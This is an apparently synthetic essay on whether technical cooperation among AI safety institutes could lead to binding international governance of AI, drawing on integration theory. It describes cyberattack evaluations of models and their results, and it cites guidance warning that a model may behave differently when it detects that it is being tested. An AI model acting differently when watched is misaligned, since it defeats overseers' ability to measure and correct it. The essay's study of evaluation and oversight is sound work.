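# Can technical cooperation between AI safety institutes spill over into binding governance?

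## What AI safety institutes do and what binding governance would require

AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and ten such bodies now belong to an international network in which they compare methods and write shared guidance. The network has no power over its members' governments or the companies that build the models. Binding governance would require rules that create legal duties, with consequences for breach, in national law or by treaty. It is still unclear whether the network's technical work could lead to such rules.

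Disagreement over whether technical cooperation can lead to binding governance rests on arguments older than AI. Neofunctionalism, a theory that the political scientist Ernst Haas drew from early European integration, holds that cooperation on one technical task creates pressure to extend it to other tasks and to place a common political authority over it. Haas called this process spillover. Critics answer that governments decide how far cooperation goes and are least willing to give up control where security is at stake. Testing whether a model can break into computer networks is closely related to security, so the critics' objection bears on cooperation in that work.

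Writers on the institutes are similarly divided. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an early and hopeful account from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expected shared definitions to give regulators a common basis for measurement and lower future barriers to trade. By April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) described the network's coordinating function as "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. That paper was too pessimistic about joint testing, since the American and British institutes published a joint test of a Chinese model three months later. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's role in the network's joint testing exercises and concluded that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give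 an institute authority over how the evaluation is designed or the resources used to run it.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, The Last Ones tests hacking ability on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart used the test in July 2026 to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once. The most capable American models averaged 28.5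 steps, and the two most reliable finished the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten.

CAISI concluded from this that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. It did not conclude more because the simulation is easier than a real attack. Nobody defends the network, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the end. Officials still have to judge how much danger an average of 17 steps represents.

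Two competent laboratories can also test the same model and report different numbers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the independent research group Epoch AI, explains why. On long tasks, scores depend heavily on the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Changing that software alone moved one model's score on a set of programming problems by up to 11% and another's by up to 15%. Scores also depend on which company hosts the model, especially when the developer lets others run it. Some hosts cut answers short or returned errors, which the testers counted as failures. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should reason, so all three effort levels produced the same performance.

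Such gaps are hard to explain after the fact. Anthropic reported that one version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 65% on a set of science questions, while Epoch AI measured about 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspected that the test settings caused the gap but could not tell which ones, because testers often don't report the wording of their prompts. The computers that run a test can also affect the score. Anthropic kept the model, tasks and software constant and still saw success rates rise when it gave the test machines more computing resources.

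A model's name also does not identify which version the laboratory tested. According to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Britain's institute, UK AISI, later recorded six in ten for a newer version under the same name. Chance could account for some of the difference, since two batches of ten attempts by a single model that succeeds half the time will differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of cases. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network that no model had solved before, so a real improvement is the more likely explanation.

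The members of the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), addressed these problems in their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They ask testers to record the prompts, reasoning effort, host, number of trials and grading method, and whether the safeguards were on. They also warn that a model may behave differently when something in the input suggests it is being tested.

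These details would matter a good deal to a legislator. Suppose a statute barred the release of any model that completes such an attack in more than half of its attempts. Two honest laboratories could test the same model and disagree about whether it may be released, unless the statute or a technical standard behind it also fixed the token limit, the surrounding software and the state of the safeguards. Agreement on method imposes no duty, but a duty to test is hard to enforce fairly without it, so the institutes' work might come to matter outside the laboratory.

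### The institutes and their network

The United States launched its institute at the same summit as Britain, in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed early in 2024. The institutes do research, test models and write guidance, but most do not regulate. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that they can neither order a company to pause a release nor impose sanctions, drawing on a 2024 survey of the British, American and Japanese institutes by Araujo, Fort and Guest. The EU's AI Office is the exception because it also has tasks under the AI Act.

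An institute without legal powers usually needs a company's consent to see a model before release. Kimi K3 was already public when the two institutes reported on it, but the testers needed the developers' help to switch off the safeguards on the closed American models in the same comparison. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute relies on companies' goodwill and that it lost early access for 17 days in autumn 2026 after a request from the White House. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the American government's framework for testing these powers is also voluntary.

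The network began with the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which ten countries and the European Union agreed to at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. They declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and said they would try to make their technical methods interoperable, so that one institute could use another's work. They did not commit to specific steps, but said these "may include" joint evaluations, shared data sets and the exchange of information about models, much of it only "where appropriate".

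The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya became a member without having signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but did not become members. China neither signed nor joined. This is a large gap, since the model in the joint test of July 2026 came from a Chinese company. It may well last, because CAISI lists countering "authoritarian influence" among its purposes in the network.

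The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" and the network as a "forum". It sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It does not provide for voting, inspection or a response to members that fail to cooperate. The members are institutes and offices, whose heads do not ordinarily conclude treaties for their states. The network changed its name in December 2025, with Britain as coordinator. The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they finished their first guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they will next address how to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

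### Binding, pooled, delegated, recognised

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes obligation, which is whether a rule is legally binding, from the rule's precision and from the delegation of power to third parties to interpret and apply it. Discussions of "giving the network teeth" tend to conflate these properties, though each can vary without the others. Technical standards are often very precise but bind nobody. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water binds its parties and is fairly precise, but the parties delegated almost no authority.

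States pool authority when they decide together under rules that bind even those who lose the vote. In the EU's Council of Ministers, for example, a government outvoted by a qualified majority must still apply the law it opposed. States delegate authority when they hand a decision to an independent body. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) shows that an organisation can have plenty of one and little of the other. The members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, decide by majority but leave its staff little beyond secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a group of South American states, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take a member to court, but governments have kept their vetoes over final decisions. Across 72 organisations, the paper finds practically no correlation between pooling and delegation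 (0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match). Scholars still often conflate them, as *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) complains.

Mutual recognition requires less. One authority accepts another's test or certificate instead of repeating it, much as a country lets visitors drive on a licence from home. No country can be outvoted, but the accepting country gives up some control because it relies on a test it did not conduct. Accreditation bodies, which vouch for the competence of testing laboratories, already have international arrangements for mutual recognition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on many indicators, rightly counts signing up to those arrangements separately from membership of the AI safety institutes' network, because joining the network does not commit a member to accept another's results.

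A scale of six steps helps to keep these apart. Children's car seats supply the everyday example.

| Step of authority | Children's car seats | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of methods | Engineers in two countries tell each other how they crash-test a seat | Institutes share test designs and software |
| 2. Common tests | Both laboratories crash the same seat at the same speed with the same dummy | Institutes run the same evaluation under the same settings |
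| 3. Mutual recognition of results | One country accepts the other's certificate and skips its own crash test | One government accepts a foreign institute's result and does not repeat the test |
| 4. Duties in national law that rely on common tests | Each country fines anyone who sells a seat that has not passed | Each country penalises a developer that releases a model without the agreed test |
| 5. Treaty duties | The countries promise one another to keep that law, and one that repeals it breaks the treaty | States owe one another the duty to require the test |
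| 6. Pooled or delegated decisions | The countries vote to raise the crash speed and the losers must comply, or an independent agency sets it | A majority of states, or an independent body, changes the test or the pass mark for all |

The network's mission covers the first two steps. States don't have to take the remaining steps in order. For example, a parliament can require testing without recognising any foreign test results, and the parties to the 1963 treaty took the fifth step but not the sixth.

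Binding rules and pooled authority are therefore separate questions. The legislatures of all ten members could require the same evaluation, backed by heavy fines, without any government giving up decision-making power. Each could repeal its law the next year. Each could also set its own pass mark, as CSIS envisaged. It compared AI with cars and aircraft, for which governments require different levels of safety but measure them on the same underlying scale. This arrangement is attractive to a government that wants to protect its sovereignty.

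Its weakness is that the test has to be replaced as models improve. By July 2026 at least five models had completed The Last Ones, and a test that most strong models pass no longer distinguishes between them. If ten legislatures replace it separately, their tests will probably diverge, and developers will face ten requirements instead of one. A common body with the power to update the test would solve that problem, and a neofunctionalist would expect problems of this kind to build pressure for such a body. A sceptic would expect governments to leave the updating to a technical committee whose advice they remain free to ignore.

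### What would count as evidence

Technical cooperation spills over into binding governance only if it changes what governments want or what they can agree on. A testing law passed after the institutes cooperated would not prove this, since legislators may have been reacting to an accident or a scandal and would have acted anyway. Mission statements and statutes show what powers exist on paper, and so which step the parties have reached, but not whether the cooperation caused it. The institutes' conduct is better evidence of how the cooperation works in practice, particularly when a government interferes with it, though three years is a short time to observe a process that took decades elsewhere. Speeches by political leaders are evidence of demand, but calling for an international body does not commit a leader to accepting decisions they voted against.

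The histories of coal and steel, civil aviation and telecommunications are long enough to follow cause and effect over decades, but they are prone to selection bias. As Hooghe and Marks observe, the organisations that scholars study most are exceptional, the EU above all, and anyone who reasons from the EU alone will overrate the chance that technical cooperation turns into political authority. Comparisons across dozens of organisations correct for this because they also include bodies such as the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation, which has existed since 1985 and scores zero on both pooling and delegation. But Hooghe and Marks's data cover only 2010, so they can show which kinds of organisation hold authority but much less about how any of them gained it.

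## The theory that technical cooperation spreads into political authority

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist who worked in Britain, set out the classic version of this theory, which scholars call functionalism, in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He was writing during the Second World War about how to prevent another. Some of his contemporaries wanted a federation of states, but Mitrany did not believe governments would give up their sovereignty all at once, as a federation required. He proposed separate international bodies for separate practical jobs. Each body's form would depend on its job, so railways might need one organisation per continent, while aviation and broadcasting needed one for the whole world. He expected borders to matter less as people came to rely on these bodies, without any government having to sign away its sovereignty.

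Ernst Haas kept Mitrany's small practical steps but gave a different account of what drives them. His book *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries had placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005), an appreciation by Haas's former students and friends, describes his theory as a more political version of Mitrany's. In Haas's account, groups inside each country compete and form alliances, and international officials look for deals that reconcile them.

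Haas also thought that the staff of international institutions had influence of their own, while Mitrany thought that an organisation's task determined what it did. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, point to two further differences. Mitrany cared about popular support, while Haas cared about the attitudes of elites. Mitrany also set no territorial limits, while Haas wrote about regions. In this last respect, the network of AI safety institutes, with one task and members on five continents, looks more like Mitrany's model.

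Haas defined integration as a process in which political actors "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre". Mitrany's theory implies that a good method for testing AI models would build up common institutions because it is useful, while Haas's implies that it would do so only if a company, ministry or party expected to gain from moving decisions to a higher level.

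### How spillover works

Leon Lindberg, who applied Haas's approach to the European Economic Community, gave the standard definition of spillover in 1963. Rosamond (2005) quotes it in full in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*. Governments first take an action for a specific goal. Spillover occurs when the "original goal can be assured only by taking further actions", which then create "a further condition and a need for more action". The definition assumes that governments keep the goal, since a government that no longer cares about it has no such need to act. Lindberg himself wrote that spillover could not be expected unless the member states had the will to proceed.

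In functional spillover, the mechanism closest to Lindberg's wording, governments cannot complete one task without taking on others. A common market in coal and steel works badly, for instance, if national transport policies obstruct the movement of ore and coal. Niemann and Schmitter give a later European example. Governments wanted people to move freely within the single market, which meant ending checks at the borders between member states. Anyone who entered one country could then reach all the others, so governments needed common rules for external borders and visas. They also needed a common asylum policy, because a person refused in one country could travel to another and apply again.

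According to Niemann and Schmitter, functional pressure works only when the people in charge find it compelling, which is more likely when the original goal is very important and closely linked to the next task. Niemann's revision of the theory also includes pressure to cooperate more closely within the same sector. This is the kind of pressure to look for among the institutes, because the question is whether authority over testing will deepen. Whether cooperation also spreads to copyright or employment hardly matters here.

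Political spillover depends on people outside the central body. Once a common institution takes decisions that affect their income, companies and trade unions have a reason to lobby it and to organise with their counterparts abroad. If they benefit, they press their own governments for more. Haas concentrated on these private groups. Lindberg paid more attention to civil servants, because the Community's working groups and committees brought thousands of national officials into regular contact. He thought they would get used to solving problems together. This process did not require a belief in European unity. Haas observed that civil servants in the coal and steel community repeatedly had to harmonise their policies just so the integrated sectors could function.

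Staff from the institutes already meet regularly and run tests together, which provides some of what Lindberg described. But the network makes no decisions, so developers have little reason to lobby it, and almost nothing of what Haas described is present.

Since the 1990s, writers have used the term "cultivated spillover" for the work of a central body that brokers larger bargains. Haas thought that governments left to themselves tend to agree only on what the most reluctant of them will accept. A mediator with some standing can do better by bringing related subjects into the negotiation, so that each government concedes one thing and gains another, which Haas called "upgrading common interests". In AI testing, one government might accept foreign test results in return for access to unreleased models, and another in return for help with training its testers. Someone with staff, time and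 the right to make proposals would have to assemble such a package. The network's coordinator, Britain, is also one of the parties. Rosamond cautions that this mechanism is less prominent in the early writings than textbooks suggest.

Peter Haas, Ernst Haas's son, offered a different account of how specialists influence governments. In 1992 he edited *Knowledge, Power, and International Policy Coordination*, a special issue of the journal *International Organization* about what he called epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. They gain influence when governments do not understand a problem and cannot foresee the results of their own choices. The experts then explain the problem, suggest what the national interest requires and sometimes take government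 posts from which they can act on their advice. In the same issue Emanuel Adler showed that experts can matter even in security, by tracing how the idea of nuclear arms control passed from American scientists and strategists into the negotiations that produced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

Expert influence of this kind needs no central body, so Peter Haas's account fits the network better than cultivated spillover does. But experts who persuade ten governments one at a time may produce ten similar laws with no common authority above them. It is unclear whether the institutes' staff form the kind of expert community Haas describes. Their joint guidance shows that they share standards of evidence, at least in part, but agreeing on how to run and report a test is much easier than agreeing on which results should block a release.

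### The argument and its conditions

Put together, the neofunctionalist case for the growth of common authority runs roughly as follows:

1. Several governments pursue a goal that none of them can reach alone, and they value it enough to keep pursuing it.
2. Cooperation on a narrow task helps, but it leaves a problem that the governments cannot solve separately.
3. Companies, officials or parties lose from that problem. They blame it on too little cooperation rather than too much, and they have enough influence to make governments listen.
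4. Someone can put together a deal that leaves every government better off.
5. Governments therefore widen the cooperation or give the common body more authority, instead of living with the problem or dropping the goal.
6. The change leaves a new problem of the same kind, and the process repeats.

If all six premises hold, authority moves upwards without anyone planning it. The fifth is the most doubtful, because governments can usually tolerate an inconvenience. In 1958 Haas thought spillover was more or less automatic, and predicted that a political community would form in Europe before the end of the twelve-year transition set by the Treaty of Rome. He later retreated from the theory for a time. Niemann and Schmitter both defend revised versions of the theory, but concede that the early versions never adequately specified the conditions for spillover.

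The theory has no timetable either. According to Ruggie and colleagues, Haas did not specify how long it would take for the links between tasks to become apparent, for interest groups to organise across borders and for officials to come up with new projects. So the lack of any common authority over AI testing after three years is weak evidence against the theory, but the missing timetable also makes the theory hard to refute.

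In *International Integration* (1961), Haas asked whether the methods developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations. By Rosamond's account, he named three background conditions: societies with many organised interests, a high level of economic development, and some convergence of ideology among the participants. Governments were also more likely to go beyond what the least willing of them wanted if they delegated some authority to an institution whose mission was "inherently expansive", meaning that it could not do its job without taking on more tasks.

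Haas doubted that these conditions would be found outside Europe. Integration in other regions, he wrote, would "obey impulses peculiar to them" and would not reveal a universal law drawn from the European example. Decades later he counted Latin America's slow integration as a successful prediction, since the conditions had been missing there. He also found few of the effects the theory predicts in his study of the International Labour Organization. The political scientist Walter Mattli, however, finds that several of Haas's insights hold up well outside Europe, though he criticizes the methods of some of the later work.

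Most of the network's members are wealthy democracies with well-organised industries, so in those two respects they resemble the countries Haas had in mind. It is less clear how far their governments agree about what AI policy is for. Delegation is absent, because no government has given the network a decision to make. Ruggie and colleagues add a condition that recurs in Haas's work: cooperation comes more easily where concern for domestic welfare outweighs concern for national power. Tests of a model's hacking ability involve both concerns. Ruggie and colleagues also point out that neofunctionalism does not explain how an organisation gains new members, so it does not help explain China's absence from the network.

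### From common tests to a body that settles disputes

For the institutes, the sequence would start with work they already do. Their scientists want common tests so they can check their own results and share the cost of building new tests. No minister has to risk political support for this work, which is probably why it came first.

Common tests also expose differences between the institutes' scores. Scientists can leave such a difference unexplained for years, and it becomes a political problem only when something depends on the score, such as permission to release the model. At least two members would therefore need laws that attach consequences to test results before anyone outside the laboratories had a strong reason to care whether the results agreed. The six-step scale places such national legal duties after mutual recognition, but in practice some of them would probably have to come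 first.

The next push would have to come from developers who face as many as ten separate tests for every release. Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz, who revived parts of Haas's theory in the 1990s, argued that demand for European rules arose this way, as businesses trading across borders realised they preferred one set of rules to fifteen. AI developers would have a further reason, since every additional institute that receives an unreleased model with its safeguards off is another place it could leak from.

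But a company that dislikes ten tests might want none, rather than one common test. It could lobby each legislature for a weaker law, or ask its home government to shield it from foreign demands. Developers are likely to ask for a common test only once they believe they can't avoid testing altogether. As long as testing is voluntary, it is easier for them to decline.

Regulators would then have to want mutual recognition, and their interests differ. A small institute gains a lot from it because it cannot test every important model itself. A government that is home to large developers would like other countries to accept its results, since that opens markets for its companies, but it has less reason to rely on a foreign laboratory's tests of those companies' models. Any minister who accepts a foreign result will also have to defend that decision if the model later does serious harm, and it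 will be uncomfortable to tell parliament that the country's own officials never tested it.

Recognition would create a problem like the one that followed the end of border checks in Europe. If a certificate from any member gave access to all ten markets, developers would have an incentive to go to the most lenient laboratory, and every country would be exposed to that laboratory's mistakes. The more careful institutes would want common accreditation, as would private testing firms that hoped for foreign customers, while weaker laboratories might resist it. Existing accreditation bodies could probably take this on without new powers. The process might well stop there, with most participants fairly content.

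Even competent laboratories will sometimes disagree. Suppose that Japan's institute certified a model and Canada's later found that it exceeded the agreed limit. If Canada were free to stop accepting the certificate, developers could not rely on recognition, but if it had to keep accepting it, Canadians would bear a risk that their own institute had identified. A body with the power to settle the dispute would solve this, but governments would have to want one, knowing they would lose some cases. The most plausible motive is commercial, since a government might decide that an occasional ruling against it would do less harm than foreign markets suddenly closing to its companies. Or it might prefer an advisory panel, which would help with the technical question and leave the decision to national governments.

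Delegated authority, the last step on the scale, would require a body whose rulings bound governments. Five things have to happen before such a body exists: disputes with real consequences, demand from companies, recognition, accreditation and agreement on a judge. As an illustration, if each had a 70% chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of all five would be about one in six. A neofunctionalist would reply that success at each stage makes the next more likely, but critics dispute this.

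### Gradual paths proposed for AI

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a project led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends the early part of this sequence. To make results easier to compare, it advises starting with the exchange of methods and joint evaluations, and then moving to "gradually explore" the mutual recognition of results. It also calls for evaluators to state the limits of each test and to separate what a model can do from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on. It suggests controlled pilots, whose lessons would inform later rules.

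Their survey of 24 countries, with data up to the end of August 2026, indicates roughly how far apart these stages are. More than half of the countries have relatively stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation protocols. Fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, have them for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. The survey combines these three in one indicator, so readers cannot tell which of them is missing. The World Internet Conference wants existing rules to work together while different systems of governance "coexist", and it does not present mutual recognition as a route to common authority.

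Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes much further. National governments would first require risk assessments before the largest training runs, and in time regulators could decide on release after independent tests. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would then harmonise and monitor the national regimes. Belfield describes five phases leading to this agency: the institutes run the first evaluations, their network develops, governments work out safeguards through the AI summits, monitoring of compliance begins, and inspectors try out audits of data centres. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, but argues that existing structures will "generate their own internal incentives and pressures" to close loopholes, harmonise standards and prevent free-riding. This argument describes functional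 spillover, although Belfield does not use the term.

Belfield's plan would build on national rules, including an American executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing power, which only a few companies can afford and which inspectors can find. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

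Belfield also relies on external pressure. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips. This strong incentive would come from the countries that control the supply of chips. If states accepted inspection to keep buying them, the institutes' cooperation might supply the agency's methods and some of its staff, but governments would have agreed to create the agency because of the exporters' leverage.

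## Why critics expect technical cooperation to stay technical

In Belfield's plan, countries accept inspection because they need chips. Critics of neofunctionalism think international authority usually comes about in a similar way, through bargains struck by governments with leverage, and that cooperation among experts has little to do with it. They don't deny that such cooperation is useful, but they doubt various premises of the argument that it leads to common authority.

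### Security and the limits of package deals

The best-known early attack came from Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard political scientist, soon after France had boycotted the European Economic Community's ministerial meetings for about seven months. In *Obstinate or Obsolete?*, Hoffmann (1966) rejected the premise that someone can put together a deal that leaves every government better off. He thought governments might accept such package deals in economic matters, where they could expect to come out ahead over time, but not in defence or foreign policy, because no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss on a vital issue. On such issues they would rather rely on themselves, even at some risk, than submit to joint decisions whose results they could not control.

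Neofunctionalists assumed that integration could take away national sovereignty piece by piece. Hoffmann pointed out that governments care about some powers much more than others. They can see when integration is getting close to those powers, and they watch it more closely as it does. Success with harmless tasks may therefore make the next step harder.

This objection applies directly to a bargain in which one government accepts foreign test results in return for access to unreleased models. A government that sees a model's hacking ability as a military asset is unlikely to trade early access to it for lower testing costs. In September 2026, a White House request interrupted Britain's early access to such models.

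Hoffmann also doubted that the governments shared a goal. The Community's six members all wanted to become richer, so they could join their economies without agreeing on what a united Europe was for. Once foreign policy came up, they had to answer that question, and they disagreed. The AI institutes could have the same problem. Their scientists can agree on how to measure models' hacking ability while their governments disagree about whether the purpose is to hold back dangerous models or to stay ahead of China.

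Neofunctionalists reply that such resistance delays integration without stopping it. Niemann and Schmitter note that the Community's tasks and authority kept growing in the longer run, despite Charles de Gaulle's boycott and Margaret Thatcher's later opposition. The end of border checks even drew governments into common work on asylum and policing, which Hoffmann would presumably have considered vital to national interests. He was also wrong to predict that arrangements halfway between ordinary cooperation and a federal state "must either snowball or roll back", since the European Union has been such an arrangement for decades.

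But his point about security has held up better. Schmitter (2002), a former student of Haas who revised the theory in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, concedes that member states have been reluctant to give the EU independent powers over taxation and security. He also writes that one of the conditions that favoured integration in Europe was that another international organisation handled the region's external security. The AI institutes cannot leave security to someone else in this way, because some of the abilities they measure are a security concern.

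### Haas's retreat and partial return

Haas lost confidence in his theory for different reasons. In *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), he called theories of regional integration "obsolescent" because governments no longer behaved as three core assumptions required. Scholars had assumed that integration would end in a definable set of institutions, that a government torn between its regional partners and outsiders should side with its partners, and that governments would proceed in small, loosely connected steps. Haas instead saw governments trying to link several problems at once, because piecemeal solutions no longer worked in what he called a turbulent industrial environment. He did not expect these efforts to produce any "final" set of regional institutions.

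This undermines the premise that each solution leaves a new, similar problem for the same governments to solve together. Their next problem may call for different partners. For example, if a member of the AI network is worried about Chinese models, it might gain more from a direct agreement with Beijing than from more guidance written by the network's ten existing members. A government that thinks AI is moving too fast for small steps might try to negotiate a comprehensive treaty with whoever is willing to sign.

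Haas softened his verdict in 2004, in his introduction to a new edition of *The Uniting of Europe*. According to Niemann and Schmitter, he thought that revised versions of the theory had benefited from research on institutions, and he described the tradition as "no longer obsolescent". This only partly revived his original theory, because the revised versions had dropped his claim that spillover was more or less automatic. They predict spillover under certain conditions, so anyone who applies them to AI has to show that those conditions hold.

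### Governments as authors of the bargain

Andrew Moravcsik developed the most influential alternative, liberal intergovernmentalism, in a 1993 article and a 1998 book, *The Choice for Europe*. *Liberal intergovernmentalism and its critics* (Kleine and Pollack, 2018) describes the theory's three stages. Governments first work out what they want, mostly in response to domestic groups that stand to gain or lose. They then bargain with one another. Finally, they design institutions to hold everyone to the bargain, giving up only as much control as this requires.

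Moravcsik tested the spillover account against the major European negotiations from the 1950s to 1992. In *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy* (2005), he concluded that governments' preferences rarely resulted from unintended spillover and that international officials were rarely decisive. If he is right, pressure for common authority does not usually come from problems left by earlier cooperation, and governments have enough expertise to put a deal together without a mediator.

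Moravcsik (2018), in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, gives the example of France accepting a common European farm policy in the 1960s. He argues that French farmers demanded income support, but continuing to subsidize their surpluses would have overburdened the French budget. A common policy offered them a protected export market in Germany, so de Gaulle overrode both the farm groups that preferred national subsidies and his own aversion to supranational institutions. A neofunctionalist could answer that the common market had made access to German customers so valuable. Still, the example suggests that even a nationalist leader will accept common authority if the domestic gain is large enough.

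Moravcsik's first stage is discouraging for AI testing. Kleine and Pollack explain that groups mobilise more easily when a policy's effects are concentrated on them than when the effects are spread thinly across many people. Compulsory testing would concentrate costs on a handful of developers and spread benefits across the public. Governments would probably hear more opposition than support, unless testing also gave developers something valuable, such as access to foreign markets.

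The bargaining stage favours whichever government can best do without an agreement. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and can test their models without foreign help. Most other network members have no comparable alternative to an agreement. Binding rules would therefore probably follow American preferences closely, and if Washington preferred no rules, the others would have little to offer in exchange for its consent.

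Moravcsik's third stage leaves a route to binding governance. Governments pool or delegate authority when each wants to be sure that the others will keep promises they might later be tempted to break. They might create an AI authority for this reason, and the institutes might write its tests. But the governments would be acting on interests they already had, so the institutes' earlier cooperation would not have caused the decision.

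### Courts, sunk costs and repeated crises

Wayne Sandholtz and Alec Stone Sweet reply that governments lose control after the bargain. Once businesses have the common rules they wanted, they test the limits of those rules in court. Each ruling makes the rules more precise and, as Niemann and Schmitter put it, moves them further from what the governments intended. Schmitter admits that early neofunctionalists underrated the European Court of Justice, which established that Community law takes precedence over national law.

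Paul Pierson, in *The Path to European Integration* (1996), accepted that governments make the founding bargains and examined what happens between one bargain and the next. Politicians give little weight to distant consequences and fail to foresee some of them, and their successors may want different things. Meanwhile, companies and officials adapt to the new rules. When a government later notices how much control it has lost, taking it back is difficult and may require the consent of all the others. France, for example, wanted the Treaty of Rome's article on equal pay for women largely to protect French industry from competitors with cheaper female labour. The article had little effect for years, but in the 1970s the European Court of Justice held that workers could rely on it in national courts.

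Each side's findings in this dispute partly reflect what it chose to study. Moravcsik studied treaty negotiations, where governments write the terms, while Sandholtz and Stone Sweet studied everyday rule-making, where courts and businesses have more influence. The disagreement hardly matters yet for the AI network, which has no treaty, no court and no rules for a company to challenge, and which a government can leave without anyone's consent. Farrell and Héritier (2005) trace institutional change to bargaining inside an existing institution rather than to technical need, and the network's members have very little to bargain over.

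Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier combined the two theories in *Failing Forward?* (2016), a study of the euro crisis. Governments could agree only on a half-measure, so they created a common currency but left banking supervision and most fiscal policy in national hands. When the crisis exposed these gaps, they set up a rescue fund and common supervision of large banks. Those reforms were incomplete too, which made further crises likely. On this view, hard bargaining between governments contributes to spillover by producing defective arrangements that later create pressure for more integration.

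The argument depends on how much members would lose by going back. Leaving the euro would have been ruinous for some members, so they had a strong reason to repair it. A government that left the AI network would lose some shared expertise and a little goodwill. A serious AI accident might lead the members to strengthen the network, but they could just as easily bypass it. Outside shocks have both helped and hindered European integration. Schmitter has pointed out that European monetary cooperation began to develop after President Nixon took the dollar off gold in 1971, while other scholars blame the decade's slow growth for making governments defensive and stalling integration.

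### Voters and the core powers of the state

Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks disputed the premise that companies, officials and parties have enough influence to sway governments. In *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009), they argued that early integration could proceed because most voters paid little attention to it. Once it became an issue in elections and referendums, voters judged it partly as a question of national identity, and governments had less freedom to make deals. Kleine and Pollack write that this theory explains Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU better than Moravcsik's does, since many people voted to leave even though they were likely to lose economically. They add that the theory has yet to produce clear, testable predictions about the effects of such political changes.

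Moravcsik doubts that opposition based on identity changes policy much. After Irish voters rejected the EU's Lisbon Treaty, 80% of no voters gave a deciding reason that was false or unrelated to Europe, or could give none. Ireland approved the treaty in a second vote. Britain's departure from the EU is harder to dismiss as symbolic. But even if Hooghe and Marks are right, frightened voters may well demand rules on AI while objecting to a foreign body that can overrule their own government.

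Philipp Genschel and Markus Jachtenfuchs studied the "core state powers" that Hoffmann expected governments to protect, including military force, policing, border control, taxation and public administration. They found that European integration has reached these powers, contrary to the simplest version of Hoffmann's argument. But it has mostly worked through common rules for how states use their own money and personnel, and much less through a common army or treasury. Conflicts over who gains and who loses are sharper when integration involves these powers than when it involves markets, and the public is more likely to notice them.

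Testing whether a model can attack a company's network comes close to these powers, because the results may interest intelligence agencies and the testers learn something about the attack. Cooperation could stall on such tests while deepening on those further from these powers, such as testing whether a chatbot answers accurately in Korean. If cooperation did extend to tests of attack capabilities, Genschel and Jachtenfuchs's findings suggest that common standards for national institutes would be easier to agree on than a common laboratory.

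### When cooperation survives without growing

Schmitter distinguished several possible outcomes in *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* (1970) and returned to them in his later revision. They differ in whether cooperation covers more tasks and whether the common body has more authority.

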